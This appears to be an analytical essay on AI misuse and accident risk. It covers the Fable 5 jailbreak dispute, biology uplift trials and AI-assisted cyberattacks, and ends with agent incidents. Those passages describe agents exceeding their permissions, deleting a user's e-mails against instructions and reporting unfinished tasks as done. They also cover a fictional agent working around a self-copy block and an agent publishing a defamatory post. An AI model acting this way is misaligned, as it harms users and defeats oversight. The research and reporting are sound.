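The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model is too dangerous to offer. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

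The first public claim of a jailbreak came almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A report from Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had much greater consequences. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's security team reportedly alerted the White House.

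On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who live in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026). The letter imposed export controls, which are legal limits on giving foreigners access to a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

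Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was checking his access automatically every minute, lost it at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The shutdown also affected people using the models for defence. Paganini reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access without notice.

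The government said little in public about its technical reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only orally. InfoQ quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as hoping that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue", that the government can then lift the controls, and that Fable returns to general release as soon as possible.

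Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing dangerous. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. In its view, Amazon's researchers had entered the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work. Anthropic warned that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company.

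The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

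Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test its fixes. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. None of these published commitments required Fable 5 to withstand every jailbreak.

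### What counts as an acceptable safeguard?

Anthropic's standard allowed some successful jailbreaks, provided that they were either narrow or required extensive resources to find, that monitoring could quickly stop them, and that the remaining risk was comparable to that of models already on sale. The government published no standard, so its view has to be inferred from its actions. It treated a demonstrated bypass of the cyber safeguards on a very capable model as sufficient reason to suspend access until the company fixed the problem.

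On the evidence available, Anthropic had the better argument about this jailbreak. If weaker public models can do the same work, blocking it in Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker. A rule against any model whose safeguards can be bypassed would also have barred every system the UK institute had tested by the end of 2025. The government restored access to a model even though Anthropic still expected people to jailbreak it in minor ways, which suggests that officials did not insist on such a rule in the end.

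The government's initial caution was still understandable. A narrow bypass can be an early sign of a broader one, and officials could not know on the first day how far this technique would extend. The comparison with other models shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, but it doesn't rule out that someone could have developed the technique further. Anthropic's tests addressed that possibility only in part, and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

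Both sides also lacked an agreed way to measure severity. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. It combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
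- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

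By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would be at or near the bottom of this scale. The scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, which is reasonable for deciding whether to recall one model, but it makes the rating depend on what competitors have released. If several companies release models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that would have been alarming a year earlier gets a low rating, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with it.

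### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Strict filters block a lot of legitimate security work. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The testers' requests look much like criminals' requests, so Anthropic blocks this work on Fable 5 until it can identify legitimate users more reliably. Anthropic also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests, such as those to look for flaws that other models could find.

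Users whom the filter moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 can lose a lot of capability. In a test of building working attacks from known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The filter is meant to keep this ability from attackers, but defenders sent to Opus 4.8 lose most of it too.

The repair that ended the suspension included a new filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 is better at cyber tasks, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Anthropic still reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch, which suggests that better filters can restore some of the harmless use that safeguards block.

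Fable 5's biology filters also caught people asking about their symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the original switches were unnecessary, so for two months the filters had mainly inconvenienced people it was willing to help.

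Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic requires data to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks it did not recognise at the time, and it acknowledges that this requirement puts it at a disadvantage with customers. A hospital or law firm may be unable to let another company keep confidential files that long. It could keep them private by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would then lose the outside monitoring that could detect misuse by its own staff.

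## What can unskilled people do with these models on purpose?

A person who gets past a model's safeguards still has to act on its answer. In the earlier invented example, *q* is the share of people who succeed at that. The evidence comes mainly from biology and computer crime. In biology, researchers have given beginners AI models and a laboratory and counted how many finish a harmless version of the work. In computer crime, investigators have reconstructed real attacks, which had victims but never came close to a catastrophe. The biology trials bear on much deadlier harm, but nobody in them was trying to hurt anyone.

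### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant methods. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

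Staff told the participants what to achieve, and the participants had to work out how and choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones. About half, chosen at random, could search the internet but not use AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure, which the team chose in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so AI gave no advantage on this measure.

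AI did seem to help participants make progress, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.75 (a reduction) to 2.6.

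Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind, but it was too small for such a difficult task. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two counts equal. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

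The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attack, with some making the work easier and others making it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a supply of materials and hourly pay, and half of them were studying biology or a related subject. A lone attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask other people for advice, all of which the trial ruled out. Hong and colleagues warn that completing separate tasks does not show that someone could set up a laboratory or run a whole project.

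Other laboratory trials are even smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a simpler task with bacteria. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

### A much larger effect on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found that AI helped beginners a great deal. "In silico" means done on a computer. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one computing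 task each, with or without AI.

The study's summary says that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Without AI, participants were right about 5% of the time, so the odds were

0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of

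0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18

This fits the increase to "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. But the problems were so hard that participants with AI got more than four in five wrong.

Beginners with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. On most tests, the best model alone outscored the beginners using models, so some beginners must have rejected good answers or prompted the models poorly.

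| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, most with a scientific background |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and computing tasks |
| Success without AI | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Success with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Safeguards on the models | Classifiers off | On |

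Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it includes anyone who did not mention a problem. It still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were weak, at least for test questions on sensitive biology. It is weak evidence of how those models would have treated an openly hostile request, and it predates the much stricter filters on models such as Fable 5.

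### Why did AI help on the computer and not in the laboratory?

A beginner can copy a test question into a chatbot because an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. In the laboratory, a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, guess which details matter and put them into words. Many people in the AI group did not use the tools fully, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The heaviest users were no more likely than lighter users to succeed with the cells.

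Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people who had AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Both explanations suggest the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing a job. If so, better chatbots might not help beginners much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice.

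They concentrated on the task of assembling pieces of DNA. The first step, choosing which pieces to use, requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But many had ordered both right and wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 went on to use a wrong combination. Another four chose the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who began the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

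If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Even so, wrong advice is consistent with the original results, in which the internet group was ahead on only one of the 22 steps, the completion of this same DNA task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent biological attacks, published both articles, and its staff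 also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the three sources are not independent.

The reanalysis is the most useful of them because it uses records of what people did. It weakens the reassuring interpretation of the laboratory trial but does not overturn it. More than half of the people who had a workable plan still failed in the laboratory, and that result covers only one of the three core tasks.

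### Are later models more dangerous?

Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026, so evidence about them is indirect. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer reveal much about what the newest models can do. Among the questions that still do, models have recently improved most on difficult ones that researchers think are relevant to real risks. But in 2025, good scores were a poor guide to how well a model's advice would work in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet it was one of the models available in the trial, where AI advice often went wrong.

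In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial explains why such studies lag behind new models. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. The post proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. If a trial found that a hosted model helped attackers more than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. The post acknowledges that this reasoning does not hold when a company cannot reverse the release, as with open weights. A trial of an open-weight model would have to finish before the release to be of much use.

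The trial also measured only what participants could get from ordinary chat, but outsiders may spend months building better tools around a model, as with the harnesses described earlier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now run some biological design software by themselves, so more people can use programs that used to require an expert. Turning a design into a physical thing still takes laboratory work.

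### Do people with some training matter more?

Some biosecurity researchers think trials with beginners test the wrong people. A trained biologist already knows how to do laboratory work, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one part of a project. If AI raises one person's chance of success from 10% to 20%, it adds as much to the expected number of successes as it would by doubling the chances of 10,000 people who each start at 0.001%.

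The limited evidence tends to support this view. In a 2024 study with GPT-4, OpenAI asked 50 experts and 50 students to plan parts of a biological attack on paper. The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy from AI as the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 trial for Mythos Preview had 33 participants with doctoral-level training in biology. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with the internet alone. The judges did not expect even the best plans to fully work. No participant in either study carried out a plan in a laboratory. A laboratory study would be hard to arrange, because experts are difficult to recruit and the work would need much stricter supervision.

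Real cases also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. One concerned the spread of bird flu between people, and another concerned the design of toxins. When Claude refused one group's request, the group took it to another company's model, which had weaker safeguards.

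These may not have been weapons projects. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the diseases involved are current threats to public health, and that armies also study infections to protect their own soldiers. Some of the researchers had hidden their locations, perhaps to keep a weapons programme secret or perhaps only because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their country. The cases show that scientists find the models useful for sensitive work, but they don't establish that anyone intended harm.

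Evidence of hostile intent is clearer with ordinary weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. It already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, but it lacked the software engineering skills that Claude supplied. Filling in a missing speciality like this may be the most common way AI helps attackers.

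A host can cut off a user's access to its model, but it can't take back software the user has already made with it. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but the group had already built a simulation program that works without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the finished system runs on local AI models.

### What do forecasters expect?

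The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The virologists were the least accurate group, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

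The institute also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the trial. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

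They then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of beginners succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the beginners with AI succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. So a fivefold gain in skill only about doubled the risk. The numbers fit a simple sum fairly well. Let *x* be the number of times the success rate of beginners with AI has grown from 5%. Then

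risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.1% × x

gives 0.3% when *x* is 1, 0.7% when it is 5, and 1.2% when it is 10, close to the median answer of 1.3%. On this reading, about two-thirds of the original risk has nothing to do with how well beginners do in a laboratory. It would come from things like accidents and attacks by experts. The remainder grows in proportion to beginners' skill, and the forecasters evidently thought that materials, motives and the later stages of an attack would still stop most people.

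A rise of 0.4 percentage points is 40,000 times the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, although that limit covered a single model rather than all models together.

After seeing the results, the forecasters did not expect a jump soon. They predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their evidence about bad advice. Forecasters overestimated AI in this trial, but Parry and colleagues note that forecasters have often underestimated it on written tests. The estimates are best read as informed opinion at the time, and they varied widely. A quarter of the original group put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

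### Computer attacks by people with little skill

AI can help a cybercriminal more than someone trying to make a biological weapon, because it can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. A cyberattack doesn't depend on keeping cells alive, each attempt costs very little, and a program that works against one victim will often work against thousands.

The best-documented case of a low-skilled attacker began in January 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work, write the software and decide what to do inside a victim's network. Amazon's investigators could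 follow this closely because the attacker had left plans, stolen data and code on a publicly accessible server.

The attacker got in by trying common passwords on FortiGate devices, without exploiting any flaw in their software. All of the devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone. The technique is old, and any of the victims could have prevented the attack with stronger passwords or a second check.

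AI let one person do more. The attacker had a large collection of custom programs, which would normally suggest a well-funded team. The programs were crude and failed in unusual conditions, but they were good enough to get the attacker further into several organisations. The attacker copied complete databases of user passwords and looked for backup servers, which criminals often disable before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. AWS does not report a ransom demand.

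The same records show that most of the attacker's attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated methods failed, because victims had repaired the flaw or closed the way in. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when conditions differed from the plan, or fix an attack program that did not work. In notes, the attacker described one victim's important systems as "well-protected". After such setbacks, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

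AWS judges that the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but it is an investigator's opinion, made without a comparison group of similar criminals who lacked AI. Counting devices rather than victims also makes the campaign look larger, because some organisations had several devices.

### More ambitious attacks

In the September report, Anthropic covers eight months of misuse that it detected and stopped, and says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. In one case, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and took over at least four sites. From another target, the activist stole about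 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen access codes for AI services, at the expense of the customers they belonged to.

This goes well beyond guessing passwords, because the activist used a weakness that the victims could not have known to repair. Anthropic presents the case as proof that AI closes the gap between low-level activists and advanced attackers. The activist's level of skill is unclear, but someone who knows where to look for stolen access codes and builds a program to test them is not a complete beginner.

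Anthropic also describes several criminals whom it links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and some did not understand the systems they were stealing from. After breaking into one software company, they stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a related theft that took about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work. Another victim, a technology company, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records.

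These people were experienced criminals, so their results show the upper end of what AI offers to someone who already has contacts, buyers and a method of extortion. The only detail that points towards physical harm is the attackers' claim that they could control the current in electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic does not report that they did so.

Ambitious attackers have failed too. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. The criminal tried more than a dozen methods, and none worked.

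### Has AI closed the gap in skill?

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for the harder task of moving from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

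On average, the least skilled users employed about 16 attack techniques and the most skilled about 20. This suggests AI has given beginners a much wider repertoire, but that does not make them nearly as dangerous as experts. A user can easily get a technique from an AI model but be unable to make it work, as happened to the FortiGate attacker. Anthropic argues that the number of techniques is a bad measure of danger, because a state-sponsored operation that received Anthropic's maximum risk score used about as many as some medium-risk users.

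According to the same analysis, the type of harness is a more reliable sign of a dangerous attacker. Dangerous attackers build software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human help. Building it takes some skill for now, but may not for much longer. Anthropic's September report says that free programs such as PentAGI, made for automated security testing, already provide much of this software to anyone who downloads them.

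Investigators' reports on these attacks need to be read with caution. Companies that sell security benefit when readers are alarmed, and Amazon's account of the FortiGate campaign ends by recommending several of its own security products. Anthropic has mixed motives, since dramatic cases make its models look powerful and swift bans make it look responsible. It says that none of the computer attacks in its September report used Fable or Mythos, the models with its strongest cyber safeguards. That is encouraging if true, but Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards and sees only what happens on its own service, so its figures would miss anyone who ran an open-weight model with the safeguards removed on a private machine.

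Even if the reports are accurate, these cases fall far short of a catastrophe. They involve stolen records, extortion, espionage and extensive repair work, and none of the reports attributes a death to them. To cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, an attacker would have to disable something many people depend on, such as payments or electricity, for a long time. The FortiGate attacker, who gave up when a victim had installed its updates, did not come close to doing that. The attacks that used previously unknown weaknesses are more worrying because ordinary good practice would not have stopped them.

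### Would terrorists use it?

A simpler reason to doubt that AI will lead unskilled people to mass murder is that terrorists have mostly preferred guns, knives, vehicles and home-made bombs, which are easy to get and known to work. An attacker who tries something new risks failing, or being caught during months of preparation. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with its money and scientists, fell far short of its aims. If most terrorists think this way, the people who would use a chatbot to attempt a biological attack are far fewer than those who want to kill.

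The computer cases are consistent with this. The FortiGate attacker used powerful AI to commit more of the easiest crimes and left the hard ones alone. Most violent people might do the same and use AI to plan the kinds of attack they already know. That could kill people, since many of the answers in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test would have given an attacker real help. But even a well-planned attack with a car or a rifle doesn't kill tens of thousands of people.

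This argument is good for most terrorists but weaker for the few who might cause a catastrophe. A thief who wants money loses nothing by switching to an easier victim, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible would kill fewer with a simpler weapon. Attackers have also avoided biological weapons partly because of the difficulty, so their past choices would be a poor guide to what they would do if AI made those weapons easier to use.

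The laboratory evidence so far favours the sceptics, because AI did not help beginners finish the work in 2025. A repeat trial in which many beginners succeeded would undermine their argument, even if no terrorist had changed plans yet. The lack of known attempts is more reassuring for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because nobody can monitor the private use of open-weight models.

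## Can an ordinary user cause catastrophe without meaning to?

Attackers are a tiny share of a popular model's users, but any user could cause harm by accident. In the earlier invented example, the attackers among a model's 100 million users caused an average of one disaster a year without safeguards. Well-meaning users would double that number if each had a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing a disaster by mistake. No test could detect a chance that small, so it matters whether there is any plausible way for an innocent mistake to become a catastrophe.

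### The question nobody asked

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a hypothetical user who asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, the user posts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean power. The user never asked whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. Other people eventually work out how, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

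The model in this story did nothing wrong by the usual standards. It followed a harmless request, only produced text, and would have told the truth about the bomb if asked. Nobody had removed its refusals or jailbroken it. But it was not required to look for dangers that the user had not thought of.

Wentworth compares a tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is acceptable for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade might do. But people will want very capable AI mainly for problems too complicated for them, where they are least likely to know what to ask. Some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth wants AI designers to build in a similar check. Designers would then have to solve the safety problem only once, instead of leaving every user to solve it each time they use the AI.

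A commenter replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having one is about 2%. But people can learn this way only if they survive the early accidents, and they might not survive the one in the story.

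Other commenters pointed out that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as a design, and that the deaths would come from deliberate misuse. Both points are fair, but the accident would be publishing the design without realizing that it was what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Accidents like this should be easier to prevent than attacks, because a well-meaning user will usually listen to a warning. Some models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test warned of the danger and then answered anyway. Such a warning would not stop a terrorist, but it might have stopped the owner of the generator. Warnings work only if the model recognises the danger and the warning reaches a person.

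### A story about agents that copy themselves

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident that begins when a small group of open-source developers builds an agent that can rewrite its own harness. They give it the goal of raising its scores on tests such as chess and mathematics. As a precaution, they add a routine that stops the agent from running copies of itself. Copies can share the work and raise the score, so the agent treats the resulting error as a bug and gets another model's help to work around it.

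| Step in the story | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hobbyists build agents around existing models | Happened: AutoGPT was already popular when the story appeared, and many others followed |
| Agents form a network and pass tasks to one another | Partly: agents post messages on Moltbook, a forum made for them |
| An agent improves its own software | Partly: some agents can edit their own instructions, and researchers have automated the improvement of a harness |
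| The agent gets around a control and copies itself to outside servers | Agents at OpenAI got around their controls in 2026, but OpenAI does not report that they copied themselves |
| Attempts to delete the copies leave only those that are hardest to find, and these spread | Fiction on this scale |
| Agents fight over servers, blackouts and shortages follow, and one agent takes control of most infrastructure | Fiction |

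Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, said that the big laboratories would always have the strongest systems and that the open-source models of 2023 were not capable enough to start such a process. He added that the story was "not completely implausible". Karl von Wendt agreed, and said the team had chosen this scenario because few people had described it, not because it was the most likely. Kokotajlo's objection is a good reason to expect the first serious accident inside a large company, but it is less reassuring about what happens later, when open-weight models reach the same level.

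### What people let OpenClaw do

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and it spread rapidly early the next year. It runs on the user's own computer, works with whichever model the user chooses and takes instructions through messaging apps. People use it to clear their inboxes, send e-mails, manage their calendars and check in for flights.

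An assistant can do these jobs only if it has access to the user's accounts. By default, OpenClaw can reach all the files, passwords and services on the personal computer where it is installed. Its developers acknowledge in their security guide that no setup is perfectly secure, and they advise people to start by giving it as little access as possible. But by default the program also runs commands without asking for approval, which the developers call a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. One of them warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier but still did not automatically isolate the code that the agent runs.

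Even experts have had accidents with OpenClaw. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told the agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her e-mails anyway. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction had worked when she tried the agent on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. When a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, the harness compresses the earlier text. Yue said that this step lost her instruction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*.

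Her safeguard was a sentence in a conversation, and the software could remove that sentence when it shortened the conversation. If the agent had been able to read messages in the e-mail account but not delete them, losing the sentence would have done no harm.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic study of six OpenClaw agents with their own e-mail accounts, lasting memory and nearly unlimited control of isolated virtual computers. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail, and they found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, passed unsafe habits to other agents and reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

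In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the e-mail containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages. After she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole e-mail account. It asked her twice to confirm, then reset the account and lost access to its own mail.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. They gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's default settings do, and let several people talk to each agent, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. Because researchers provoked most of the failures, the study is better evidence about manipulation than about accidents. In one real accident, an agent told to check its e-mail and reply when appropriate kept answering the same messages, because nobody had told it when to stop. Somewhat reassuringly, the agents rarely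 took the initiative, even when their owners told them to, and kept asking for instructions.

### Who attacked Scott Shambaugh?

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small improvement. Shambaugh declined it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

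The agent's anonymous operator came forward a few days later. In a statement quoted in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. When the agent reported someone's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints the agent's personality file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down. Agents can edit this file, so the operator may not have written every line.

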